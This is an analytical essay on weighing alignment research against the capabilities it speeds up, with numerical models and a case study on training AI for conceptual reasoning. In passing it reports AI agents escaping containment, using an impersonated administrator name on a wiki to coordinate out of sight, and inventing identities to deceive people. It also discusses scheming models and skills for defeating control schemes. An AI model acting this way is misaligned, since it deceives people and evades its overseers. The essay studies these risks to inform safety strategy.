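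Now suppose the other safety group has almost finished the same tool, including the explanations, and plans to share it privately with trusted overseers, so only 5% of the team's alignment unit is additional. The team publishes its version with an impressive demonstration, investors conclude that reliable AI agents are close, and the new money multiplies the capabilities effect by 50. Alignment gains 0.9 days, but dangerous AI arrives about 46 days sooner, for a net loss of about 45 days.

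| | Alignment ready sooner by | Dangerous AI sooner by | Change in alignment's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything additional, no new investment | 18 days | 0.9 days | +17 days |
| 50% of alignment and 10% of capabilities additional | 9.1 days | 0.1 days | +9 days |
| 5% of alignment additional, capabilities effect multiplied by 50 | 0.9 days | 46 days | −45 days |

The loss depends on a very large effect. With dangerous AI two years away, new investment would have to raise the world's capabilities output by nearly 7% throughout those two years. The 46 days are also more than Christiano's highest estimate for the entire release of ChatGPT, but within the range the critic's figures give for RLHF. To expect the loss, an evaluator has to believe both that the critic was roughly right about RLHF and that the error-finder could be a similar breakthrough.

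But even an unlikely loss could make the project harmful on average. If these were the only two possibilities, that would happen once the chance of the 45-day loss rose above about 17%. An evaluator who thought the chance was 5% would approve the project, with an expected gain of about 6 days.

The evaluator can improve on these guesses before the team publishes. Developers may say in confidence whether they have a similar tool, and their job advertisements may show whether they are hiring to build one. Other safety groups can say how far along they are. Investors' interest is harder to predict, but the team could show an early version to a few potential customers under a confidentiality agreement and ask whether it would change what they buy. If the tool would let them use agents for work they currently give to people, the evaluator should take the larger multipliers seriously.

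## Counting the effects on release decisions and public concern

A company that uses the error-finder might release a model it would otherwise have held back, and the public might worry less about AI if models made fewer visible mistakes. Neither reaction adds a unit of research to alignment or capabilities, but both could matter more than the research the error-finder does add.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities the world needs: safety progress (developing more capable AI safely), risk evaluation (telling how dangerous a step in development would be), and capability restraint (slowing down or stopping when safety requires it). An alignment unit measures only safety progress. A project could increase safety progress and still do net harm by weakening restraint.

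### Good behaviour as a condition of release

A company can't easily sell a model that misbehaves. In an example that goes back to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, a house-cleaning robot that occasionally killed babies would not be profitable, so its makers would have to keep it off the market until they fixed the fault. Alignment research that fixes misbehaviour therefore removes a reason to delay release.

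That would be fine if companies released models only when the benefits to everyone outweighed the risks. But a company receives the profits from a release, while the whole world would suffer a catastrophe, so the company will probably accept more risk than the world should. Suppose a company releases any model that it thinks has less than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the error-finder halves that chance. If the next model has a 1.8% chance without the error-finder, the company would have released it anyway, and the error-finder lowers the risk to 0.9%. If the model has a 3% chance, the company would have held it back, but the error-finder lowers the risk to 1.5%, so the company releases it and exposes the world to a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

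With these invented numbers, the tool does harm on average if there is more than a 37.5% chance that the company would have held the model back. The calculation favors the critics of prosaic alignment by assuming that a model held back is never released. But it also assumes that the company estimates the risk correctly. A tool that removed the visible errors and left the hidden ones might lower the company's estimate much more than it lowered the real risk.

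The argument also depends on how AI systems fail. If a slightly better-aligned system does slightly less damage, alignment research reduces the harm from each release even when it makes releases more frequent. The worst case is that very capable systems are either safe or catastrophic, and researchers are nowhere near making them safe. A little more alignment work then hardly changes the chance of disaster, but it makes the weaker models that come first profitable, and their good record encourages their developer to build the next one.

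Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, calls it naive to think that companies would slow down if they couldn't align their current models. Releasing them is too profitable, so companies would find superficial tricks that seemed to work but failed disastrously in unfamiliar situations. Halberstadt strongly favours a slowdown or pause but thinks it would take regulation, because companies can't meaningfully slow themselves down. If this is right, good alignment research replaces bad fixes and doesn't bring the release forward.

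Ashe Vazquez Nuñez asked in the comments whether the argument would change if "cheap tricks" already described the work that people call prosaic alignment. Halberstadt conceded that the argument would be moot if better and worse techniques left models of the same capability equally aligned, but thought it blatantly false that they do. Halberstadt argued that even going from 90% to 99% reliability would be worthwhile, because the difference might save us. This reply answers the question only for research that makes models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the tricks would fail. A method that improves behaviour only in situations developers already test is hard to tell apart from a trick.

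Companies may also find tricks harder to get away with than Halberstadt suggests. Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a company can't fake an alignment evaluation for long. If its published tests show an honest model and users discover within 48 hours that it lies constantly, the company has fooled only the few people who read such documents, and for about a day. Users can therefore enforce some standard of behaviour, but only for faults that show up in ordinary use. The brake probably works for these faults, at least for a while, but the error-finder would also fix them first. The market provides almost no brake against rare or deliberate failures, which worry alignment researchers most, so alignment research has almost none to remove there.

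An evaluator should worry more about the release effect when a project mainly fixes faults that customers complain about. But this is also the work companies are most likely to fund themselves, so even without the project the fault would not have delayed the release for long, which makes the effect smaller.

### Fewer warning shots

Well-behaved models may also leave the public too calm. A warning shot is a visible but limited AI failure that might prompt people to slow development. If alignment research prevents the limited failures without preventing the catastrophic one, people lose the evidence that would have persuaded them to act in time.

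Good behaviour in present models can be very reassuring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a typical person would reach, though narrowly. Someone who noticed only how well Claude behaved, and did not share Hubinger's worries about later systems, could easily conclude that there was no reason to slow down.

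The events of 2026 suggest that prosaic alignment has not yet ended warning shots. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes three major incidents in which AI agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. Some posted under a copy of an administrator's name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a Latin one. In another, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities to deceive people. Increasingly concerned researchers then called for a slowdown.

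These incidents also show that people can't take warning from a failure until someone notices it and makes it public. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki many months before the news came out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same name, says that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and people didn't learn until August that things had been much worse.

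The error-finder could therefore lead to more warning shots or fewer. An outside tester could use it to find and publish errors in a model's reasoning that would otherwise stay hidden. But a developer who used it to filter training data would remove many of the same errors before anyone outside the company saw them. The team could preserve some of the evidence by publishing the serious errors it finds before helping anyone fix them.

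A rough calculation shows how large the loss would have to be. Let w be the chance that a serious public failure occurs before dangerous AI arrives, v the share of such failures that the tool prevents, r the chance that one of them leads governments to slow development, and d the length of the slowdown in days. The expected loss is

w × v × r × d days.

Suppose w is 40%, v is 10%, r is 20% and the slowdown would have lasted a year. The loss is about 3 days, which leaves most of the 17 days alignment gained on the days test. If the slowdown would have lasted ten years, the loss is about 29 days, which exceeds the gain, so the project does harm. But preventing a tenth of all serious failures is a lot to expect from one tool. If v is 1%, the loss is about 3 days even for the ten-year slowdown.

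A slowdown could also have causes other than accidents. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the speed of AI development before long, perhaps because of continued loss-of-control incidents and misuse, or perhaps because rapid progress itself alarms policymakers. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, begins the case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* with how drastically fast AI has advanced since about the summer. To the extent that speed alone can cause a slowdown, r is smaller, because r should include only slowdowns that would not have happened without the accident.

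Some people would nevertheless postpone alignment work until just before it becomes essential, so that the warnings can come first. This is dangerous because a limited failure can still kill people, and nobody can choose its size in advance. Some dangers may not give limited warnings at all. Cognitive Revolution contrasts hacking, where AI would attack easy targets before hard ones, with biological weapons, where an attack either starts a self-sustaining pandemic or does not. Postponing would also leave no time for work that has to be done in sequence. A researcher who held back the error-finder for this reason would be giving up a fairly predictable benefit for the chance that an accident would frighten governments without being too large to survive.

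### The exchange between Herd and cousin_it

The warning-shot argument was part of a wider debate in late 2026 over whether alignment work and efforts to slow AI get in each other's way. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) contrasts Plan A, a global pause, with Plan C, in which the race continues and the leading safety-minded companies use their lead to do alignment research. Alexander supports Plan A but objects to sacrificing Plan C for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that many of the disputed actions help both plans, though by different amounts. Mowshowitz agrees that much of the chance of success may lie outside a global pause, and considers this Alexander's strongest point.

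In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, and LessWrong user cousin_it discussed where money and effort should go. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both agreed to stop. Unlike in their previous debate, they convinced each other on many points, and their positions "converged a lot".

Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a joking summary written by an AI model, briefly describes the exchange. By this account, cousin_it's side held that activism for a slowdown is undervalued, because AI companies move faster than society does. Its example was Ralph Nader, who helped make cars safer without ever working on car technology. Herd's side held that the answer depends on the particular project and can't come from broad arguments. It offered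 simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own estimates.

According to the exchange, some alignment work may do net harm by hiding evidence of misalignment, which makes people less afraid and less careful, but refusing to do that work until the last minute is like playing chicken with the headlights out.

The two unknowns that matter most to Herd are how hard alignment is and whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. In an older post in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd argued that people must stop AI development or probably die if alignment is very hard, and should mainly work on alignment if it is easier. According to Barlark, Herd called the second question the top research priority in the exchange and described present guesses as mostly vibes.

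A minimal model, which is an illustration and not a copy of theirs, shows why difficulty matters so much. Let q be the chance of a slowdown, S the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and N the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is

qS + (1 − q)N.

If a project raises both S and N by e but lowers q by h, the overall chance changes by

e − h(S − N).

The project therefore does harm if h is greater than e/(S − N). The table applies this to three invented cases, with changes in percentage points.

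| Difficulty of alignment | N | S | Direct gain e | Fall in q that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 80% | 90% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hard | 30% | 60% | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Very hard | 5% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the earlier example, a tool that prevented a tenth of serious failures would lower the chance of a slowdown by 0.8 percentage points (40% × 10% × 20%). It would do good on balance only if alignment was fairly easy. A tool that prevented one failure in a hundred would lower the chance by 0.08 percentage points, and would do harm on balance only if alignment was very hard. Pessimists about alignment therefore have reason to worry about even slight effects on public concern, because they expect little from the research and a great deal from a slowdown.

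Herd and cousin_it ended up in favour of both alignment research and slowdown efforts. In a comment on Halberstadt's post, Herd wrote that the two contribute to survival in different possible worlds. Herd had never seen anyone weigh the benefits and harms at length and conclude that independent alignment research should stop, and thought such research interfered with slowdown efforts only to a limited extent.

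Barlark also reports their view that, ideally, under 5% of alignment staff at AI companies would resign publicly, along with a larger share of capabilities staff. A few public resignations could raise concern, but if everyone who was worried left, only optimists would remain to decide what to release. The same reasoning favours some restraint by the error-finder's team. Publishing a few alarming failures may raise more public concern than refusing to build the tool would, without any loss to the alignment field.

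### Methods that companies want to adopt

The case for a negative alignment tax is that if a method makes a system both safer and more useful, companies will adopt it to stay competitive, whatever they think about the risk. On this view, usefulness to companies, which was a danger in the arguments so far, is the reason a safety method succeeds. In the ideal case, a technique would remove the danger completely and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it.

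Defenders of this view would probably prefer such a method to one that made models equally safe with no effect on capabilities. That reverses the usual treatment of a capabilities externality. Suppose a version of the error-finder that can't be used in training also produced one alignment unit, but only a fifth of companies would run it. If its benefit depends entirely on companies using it, it saves alignment about 4 days. The original version has a net gain of 17 days if every company adopts it, so the wider adoption more than makes up for the 0.9 days by which it speeds up capabilities.

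RLHF is the usual example. It made models more pleasant to use and less likely to produce toxic or dangerous answers, and the leading companies adopted it for commercial reasons. It may also have drawn in investment that sped up the race. Another example is rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. Defenders pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, which did four times as well on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks. But a critic noted that OpenAI didn't say in its documentation whether it had trained them this way.

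In a related strategy that Amodei calls a race to the top, Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. But Amodei now thinks that fully addressing the risks also requires slowing capabilities, which suggests that making safety attractive has not been enough.

One objection to the negative alignment tax is that companies can often adopt the useful part of a method and leave the rest. For example, an agent can predict the consequences of each action before taking it, and its developers could have it check whether the action will work, what it will cost, or whether it is ethical. Adding the ethics check takes slightly longer, so the safe version still carries a small tax even though it shares nearly all its design with the version that lacks the check. Companies could also adopt only part of the error-finder. A company that wants better training data needs to know which solutions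 are wrong, but it doesn't need explanations that a person can check.

Another critic distinguished the average effect of alignment work on a system's usefulness from the extra difficulty of building safe transformative AI rather than the nearest dangerous kind. Even if everyone adopted methods that made products safer and better, that extra difficulty could remain large, and the easiest very powerful system to build could still be dangerous. Defenders accepted this distinction. Their argument therefore works for methods that change which powerful system is easiest to build, and improved product quality alone does not show that a method does this.

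A harsher objection is that RLHF teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, and so hides failures instead of preventing them. The same critic added that the technique can train an AI to remove spam or to write spam that people fall for, and that writing it is easier than removing it. The defenders replied that models that told anyone who asked how to make anthrax would increase the danger to society, and that techniques like RLHF are largely why leading models don't do this by default. This reply is convincing for present misuse, but it doesn't address the worry about systems clever enough to do harm that nobody recognises.

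For the error-finder, the argument depends on whether a company would lose anything by removing the explanations. If the explanations help engineers repair faults faster, commercial pressure will keep this safety feature in use. If they only slow the program down, most companies will probably remove them, and the team should count the adoption as a capabilities gain with little alignment benefit.

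### Who will use the result

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on the people who receive it. Users can ask an obedient AI to help build an unsafe one, which coding assistants now make easy, and they can ask a truthful AI for the facts they need to do so. Companies almost immediately use any improvement in making AI do what they want, in both their products and their engineers' tools. Critch therefore thinks advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer.

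That need not make them harmful. Critch was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public quickly, because it helped people understand what AI could do. On this view, an earlier release can raise public concern, contrary to the warning-shot argument. This is plausible when a model's abilities surprise people more than its good behaviour reassures them, as seems to have happened with ChatGPT. Critch has no simple rule for predicting which advances will help, and recommends thinking through how particular people will use the result.

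The error-finder's team could start by considering how its known users would use the tool. An outside tester would use the explanations to decide whether a model is fit to release, which improves risk evaluation and might give a company or a government grounds to delay the release. A company's monitoring staff could catch bad behaviour in a deployed model. Its training staff would mostly want a fast score for each solution, and would use it to make the next model more capable and less obviously flawed. Publishing the whole tool would serve all of them. The team could instead give testers the full version first, and delay or withhold the version fast enough to filter training data.

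## Judging a live case: training AI systems to help with alignment

In 2026, AI safety researchers argued over a real proposal that raises most of the same problems as the error-finder. Its supporters want to improve the skills that alignment research depends on, such as philosophical reasoning, so that AI systems can do more of the research themselves. Because they intend to increase capabilities, rather than doing so as a side effect, supporters have to show that they can advance a few useful skills much more than dangerous ones.

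### What supporters want to bring forward

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out a detailed version in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, which studies how to reduce the risk from AI systems that may be misaligned. They use "deference" to mean handing virtually all safety work to AI systems, including aligning the next generation and choosing a strategy. They think doing this in a hurry would be very risky and would much prefer more time. But if nobody can get more time, they want to defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because more capable systems are more likely to be schemers, which behave well to hide their own aims.

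Companies have strong commercial reasons to train AI to write code and do AI research, but less reason to train it to judge questions whose answers nobody can check, such as how the world should manage the risks from AI. If those skills lag, developers may have to keep raising general ability until the skills appear, and by then the systems will be harder to trust. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want to strengthen the lagging skills directly, so that AI can automate safety work before it reaches more dangerous milestones.

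They accept that this might speed up AI progress somewhat. They are much less keen on making AI more useful in general, which would clearly speed up progress and which they think is usually a poor use of effort. Their methods are fairly ordinary. Developers could train models on tasks that need difficult judgement but can still be scored, such as forecasting, and pay people for feedback on questions that can't. They could also run experiments to see which kinds of training improve the skill they want.

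In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Wei Dai chooses a different skill, strategy. An AI system that was good enough at strategy might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI, is too dangerous to attempt yet, and might help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, so that aligned systems could help align their successors, but now thinks this may be too hard. Like philosophy, strategy gets little feedback from reality, but its goal is clearer and developers already know how to train simpler versions of the skill. Dai warns that if the systems were misaligned, better strategy would help them take over.

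One commenter objected that plenty of people already understand strategy well enough to see that nobody should build superintelligence now. The commenter argued that these people lack the power to coordinate the world, and that an AI with the same insight would need that power too. Another expected strategic competence to rise with general ability anyway, in which case working on it would add little. Greenblatt and Stastny also point out that an AI with good judgement might tell a company's staff that the company was being reckless, which would give the company a reason to train that judgement out.

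### Why an equal trade in days fails

The days test needs a small change for this case, because AI systems will do some of the alignment work. Let S be the number of days until AI can do useful alignment research, and D the number of days until dangerous AI arrives. Until S, the alignment field does one day's work per day. After S, AI labour lets it work m times as fast. If S comes before D, the work completed by the time dangerous AI arrives is

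S + m(D − S).

A project that brings S forward by x days and D forward by y days changes this amount by

(m − 1)x − my,

which is positive when

x/y > m/(m − 1).

If m is 10, x has to be at least 1.11 times y, so an equal trade in days narrowly fails. This is because the AI systems would have as long to work as before, but people would have less time before the systems were ready. If AI only doubles the pace of alignment research, x has to be at least twice y.

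Supporters have reason to expect m to be large, or at least they need it to be. If a rival company is three months behind and the remaining safety work would take people 25 years, AI has to do the work 100 times as fast. The formula treats all the work as interchangeable, so it overstates the proposal's benefits if much of the work has to be done in sequence.

A project aimed at a neglected skill looks likely to pass, since it should move S by far more than D. The 2026 dispute was mostly about whether researchers can move one date without moving the other, and whether S is late because of a lack of skill.

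### The same weaknesses in both fields

A critic of these proposals argued on LessWrong that the two dates are hard to separate. Current AI systems have poor judgement, handle messy concepts badly and are unreliable when nobody can check their answers. These weaknesses slow both alignment research and AI development, so fixing them would speed up both. The critic worried most about reasoning without checkable answers, because inventing new model designs or training methods seems to require a lot of it.

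*Anti-Slop Interventions?* had earlier drawn a more hopeful conclusion from much the same overlap. Slop is AI output that looks competent but isn't. If people are more likely to lose control because they relied on slop than because an AI was scheming, alignment and capabilities researchers share an interest in reducing it. But the trade could still be a bad one, because a general cure for slop could bring D forward by as much as S, and then the project would fail.

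A researcher who builds datasets for improving conceptual reasoning answered the critic at length in the comments, arguing that philosophy and AI research have less in common than the critic supposed. The researcher gave creativity as an example. In mathematics, a developer can generate an enormous number of attempts at a problem, check them automatically and reward the rare one that contains a clever new idea. Nobody can reliably find the one brilliant philosophical answer among a billion confused ones, so trying to would mostly train the model on noise or teach it to fool its grader. Someone who wanted to make AI systems creative at AI research would therefore train them on checkable tasks, and philosophy would be one of the last things they tried.

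This is a good argument that companies won't use philosophy to build better AI researchers. It is weaker as an argument about side effects, because a very inefficient way to improve a skill may still improve it slightly. The defender accepted that the effect was probably not zero but saw no reason to think it was large. Another commenter agreed and doubted that a model as good as human philosophers would help anyone discover the next major advance in model design. That commenter thought capabilities progress depended on narrower skills, such as running large training pipelines.

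The separation is clearest for questions about values. AI research comes down to predicting what will work, but much of moral philosophy doesn't, so a model could improve at one without improving at the other. One commenter thought philosophy was worth some additional risk of extinction because, if there are moral truths and people are wrong about them, aligning AI with present values might be worse than extinction. That argument would justify a much harsher trade than anyone else in the exchange defended, but only for someone who accepts a good deal of contested moral philosophy.

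### How far training transfers

The critic gave two examples of narrow work with broad effects. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. The prompt "let's think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but the idea behind it led to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. A method for improving one skill may rest on a general mechanism, and companies can apply that mechanism to other skills once they see it work.

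The defender regarded these as exceptions. Capabilities researchers had told the defender that training on one kind of task usually doesn't generalise very far at smaller scales, and that philosophy datasets were too different from what customers ask models to do. Teaching models to reason for longer and to follow instructions did generalise well. Pre-training does too, but it takes enormous amounts of varied data. The defender did not claim to be an expert on this.

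A small observation from the defender's own work supports the idea that a model's weaknesses can be specific to a subject. While the team was building a dataset on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 sometimes justified a choice by writing that 0 was greater than 1. The defender couldn't remember these models making such absurd errors in other mathematical work. The models presumably knew the arithmetic but failed to use it in an unfamiliar setting, which a few examples might correct without teaching them any new mathematics.

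Greenblatt and Stastny expect more transfer than the defender does. They think that if AI is powerful enough for deference to be plausible, developers will very probably see substantial transfer between different kinds of training. This would help the proposal by letting developers improve judgement on uncheckable questions through training on checkable ones. But gains in philosophy could also carry over to AI research. In the earlier OpenAI experiment, training data about health improved a model's conduct on tests unrelated to health. That also makes broad transfer plausible, although the experiment concerned traits such as honesty, not skill at reasoning. Supporters who rely on broad transfer for the benefits need a specific reason to expect narrow transfer when they estimate the harm.

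Researchers at Redwood and Anthropic now have a way to measure part of this. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three benchmarks for questions that people have to settle mainly by argument:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a position, as closely as possible to experts' ratings | 60% | About 85 |
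| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that are logically consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

A consistent model, for example, never gives two events together a higher probability than one of them alone. Experts don't agree perfectly, so the ceiling for LMCA is below 100 and the ceiling for the whole index is about 91. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6.

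Some results suggest that conceptual reasoning is partly separate from general ability. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks, but not on this index. Yet scores for the companies' most capable models had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, so the skill also seems to improve with general ability. Neither result shows whether training a model in philosophy would make it better at AI research.

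The index is also an imperfect unit of progress. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in LMCA, so a higher score partly means closer agreement with Cooper. Experts agreed with each other far more than they agreed with models, so the ratings aren't arbitrary. Still, a model trained heavily on the ratings might copy the experts' mistakes as well as their insights.

Researchers could test this by repeating OpenAI's two-model experiment with philosophical arguments as the replacement data, then evaluating both models on the index and a set of AI research tasks. The critic promised to reconsider if people could show examples of narrow gains with no general mechanism behind them. A large gain on the index with no gain on the research tasks would be a good start, though the same method might still improve AI research if somebody changed the data.

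### Whether neglected work can overlap with crowded work

The critic also accused some supporters of inconsistency. When describing the benefits, they say conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies ignore it, but when asked about the harm, they say outsiders can hardly speed up AI because companies have invested billions and found all the easy gains. The critic doubted that the work could be very tractable and overlap with capabilities research if capabilities research had no easy gains left.

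The defender saw no contradiction and compared philosophy to Ainu, a language of northern Japan with very few living speakers. Suppose one of those speakers wants AI models to speak Ainu. They could make a model far better at debating ethics in Ainu without knowing how to improve its debating in English, even though the two tasks overlap heavily.

The two sides seem to mean different things by overlap. In a simple model, performance is G + P in philosophy and G + R in AI research, where G is general reasoning and P and R are skills specific to each subject. The subjects overlap because both need G. If companies have taken the easy gains in G and R but ignored P, a good dataset can raise P a lot without improving AI research. In that case, all three of the critic's claims are true. But if the dataset works by raising G, AI research improves too, and supporters can't call the gain easy while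 denying that any easy general gains exist.

The objection is therefore fair against anyone who promises to improve a model's general judgement without speeding up AI development, but not against a team that can list particular faults in how models do philosophy. The comparison with Ainu shows that such a team's position is consistent. It can't show that philosophical method is in fact separable from general reasoning, because vocabulary is easier to separate.

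The defender agreed that training techniques tend to generalise and preferred to work on data. Researchers could record philosophers' discussions, write tests for developers to aim at, or do the tedious work of adapting an existing technique to philosophy. Some techniques might still help philosophy in particular. In mathematics, developers can reward a model for answers that a computer has checked, so they have little use for having another AI judge the answers. Philosophy has no such checks, so this weaker method could be valuable there. But many people are already exploring such methods, and the defender didn't think they were very promising to work on.

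Real research programmes mix the two kinds of work. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a project description for trainee AI safety researchers, lists both creating datasets and testing whether training ideas raise conceptual reasoning scores. A funder who finds the critic partly convincing could pay for the datasets and be stricter about the training ideas. The same rule would count against the error-finder, a technique that developers could apply to reasoning in almost any subject.

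### Redundancy and opportunity cost

The defender thought the main reason to avoid working on general skills was that the team could spend its time on something useful instead, rather than capabilities externalities. Companies already try so hard to make AI good at AI research that outsiders can barely affect the result. If a new general technique works, other researchers or a future AI model will probably find it anyway, which would make the team's work redundant.

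Suppose m = 10 and a general technique would bring both S and D forward by 30 days if nobody else could find it, but only 1% of that gain is additional. Both dates then move forward by 0.3 days, and the alignment field loses the equivalent of 0.3 days of its present work. If the same team could have built a dataset that added 20 days of work, choosing the technique means a total loss of 20.3 days, nearly all of it from giving up the dataset.

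This reasoning holds only if other people are close to the same result. It does not apply to a discovery that everyone else has overlooked. Such discoveries exist, and chain-of-thought prompting, which spread slowly, may be one. The critic also pointed out that the best openly available models may be easier to advance than the best models inside companies, and could also be dangerous. A technique that a leading company already has might be new to people who build on open models.

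The defender's own projects also take resources from other work, which counts against them. The critic was confident that these projects take unnecessary risks when other work looks equally promising, but not that they do net harm. Examples of that work were studying the middle stages of training systematically and stopping models from recognising when people are testing them. The defender answered that one can object to any alignment project by naming another that lacks its risk, although the other project will have its own difficulties. That is true, but a funder with a limited budget still has to rank the projects.

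To rank a conceptual reasoning project, the funder needs to know how soon models would gain the skill without it. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August 2026 that models would begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year. If a new dataset took six months to build and get into a model's training, it could bring that point forward by six months at most. Projects on harder skills may be able to bring them forward by more. Companies get quick feedback when a model writes bad code, but not when it gives bad strategic advice about AI risk, so Greenblatt and Stastny expect commercial pressure to lead to only part of the work needed for deference.

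### Dangerous skills that nobody is training

The defender was more worried about skills that would help an AI take over but that companies have little reason to develop, such as finding flaws in control schemes. Since nobody is deliberately training models to do this, one small project could make them much better at it.

The harm is greatest if the lack of that skill is the main thing holding back dangerous AI, because the days test then compares the project with one slow line of work rather than the whole capabilities field. Defenders of the one-for-one argument say that progress matters more in a small field, and this also applies when the small field is dangerous.

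Work on conceptual reasoning might involve some of these skills. DTBench includes questions about how a model should act when others can predict its behaviour or when it deals with near copies of itself. A model that reasoned well about its copies might cooperate with them more easily, which would be a problem for control schemes that use one copy to watch another. More training on this benchmark would probably add little, since Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the questions correctly. But a team can check new data for the same problem before training on it, and leave out material on evading oversight unless the benefit is large.

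### Skill or trust

Handing research to AI requires systems that are both good at it and trustworthy. The critic expected trust to be harder to achieve. Current models can be dishonest, flatter their users and depart from the written principles their developers give them, and stranger training methods may make this worse. Research skill will probably come with general ability. If people are waiting until they can trust the systems, making the systems more skilled doesn't bring S forward.

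The defender replied that current models are already aligned enough that making them more skilled would help. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more useful for empirical alignment research than Opus 4.1 was, and the defender expected fairly ordinary capabilities work to produce similar gains in conceptual research. The critic answered that when the stakes are high, making an AI a better researcher will mean making it one that people can trust, because alignment results are so hard to check.

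Both are probably right about different stages. A person who supervises an AI assistant can ignore its bad ideas, so extra skill is useful even if trust is limited, but under deference nobody can catch every bad idea. Greenblatt and Stastny set scheming aside as a separate problem for most of their discussion. On the default path, they attribute somewhat more of the risk to AI systems that lack alignment, wisdom or competence in other ways than to scheming. But for a careful developer with months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming, and better philosophy doesn't remove that risk.

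They also admit that testing will be difficult, since people may need months or years to check a project that would have taken them years to do. One suggestion is to test whether an AI can reproduce or improve on unpublished research from groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because it could not have memorised the answers. Success would be good evidence of skill, but a scheming AI might do just as well.

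An evaluator can include this uncertainty in the formula. Let p be the chance that skill, and not trust, determines when AI can do useful alignment research. The expected change in completed work is then

p(m − 1)x − my.

The table uses m = 10 and x = 30 for two illustrative projects: a narrow dataset that brings dangerous AI forward by 1 day and a general technique that brings it forward by 10 days.

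| Project | Chance that skill is the bottleneck | Expected change in alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dataset | 50% | +125 days |
| Narrow dataset | 10% | +17 days |
| General technique | 50% | +35 days |
| General technique | 10% | −73 days |

The dataset passes if p is above about 4%, while the technique passes only if p is above about 37%. So someone who largely agrees with the critic about trust could still support the dataset, if the 1-day estimate is roughly right.

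But more AI labour does not help every plan. Campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new line of research and developing ways to verify how companies use their computing power all take time, and they lose y days. A commenter argued that additional AI labour should make up for the lost time. The critic doubted that AI from six months in the future would make it much easier to get a bill through Congress, but thought it would help AI developers a lot.

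Dai's plan aims to help with a pause directly. But the critic expected companies to have the best models and the most computing power, and to use any improvement in lobbying skill to argue against a pause. The defender, wary of training AI to persuade, would therefore train it to assess whether a pause is justified, which should favour whichever side is right. That seems safer, though an accurate assessment will achieve little if the people in charge ignore it.

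Losing the single day in the dataset example would hardly matter to a campaign of this kind, but it could lose months to a technique that changed AI development as much as step-by-step reasoning did.

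## Guarding against motivated reasoning and choosing a rule

The conceptual reasoning dataset passed its test largely because of a guess that it would bring dangerous AI forward by only one day. The people best able to make such guesses usually want to do the work, and the estimates are uncertain enough that a sincere person could conclude either that the work passes or that it fails.

The error-finder shows how easily this can happen. Three of the earlier steps reduce its 18-day alignment gain: the share of the result that carries over to dangerous systems, the chance that parallel work is the bottleneck, and the share that would not have come about anyway. If an evaluator sets each at 50%, the gain is about 2.3 days. At 80% each it is 9.3 days, and at 20% each it is 0.15 days. All of these percentages are defensible, yet the largest gain is 64 times the smallest. If half of the capabilities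 result would not have come about anyway, the project makes dangerous AI arrive about 0.5 days sooner, so it passes easily on the high estimates and fails on the low ones.

A commenter on Soares's note wrote that most of the ways a project might advance alignment haven't happened yet, so people can argue for whatever conclusion they like, and they will want to conclude that their own work is good on net. The commenter called this "a classic case of suspicious and surprising convergence", meaning that the project someone already wanted to do also turns out to be good for the world.

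In *Dual useness is a ratio*, Jim Babcock predicts that people who join OpenAI to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a ratio "just barely good enough that they can tell a positive story" to their acquaintances. Babcock expects people with many ideas to do better than people committed to one, because they can drop the ideas with poor ratios. A funder could therefore ask the error-finder's team which projects it has dropped because of their effect on capabilities. If the team can't name any, the ratio probably had little influence on its choice of project.

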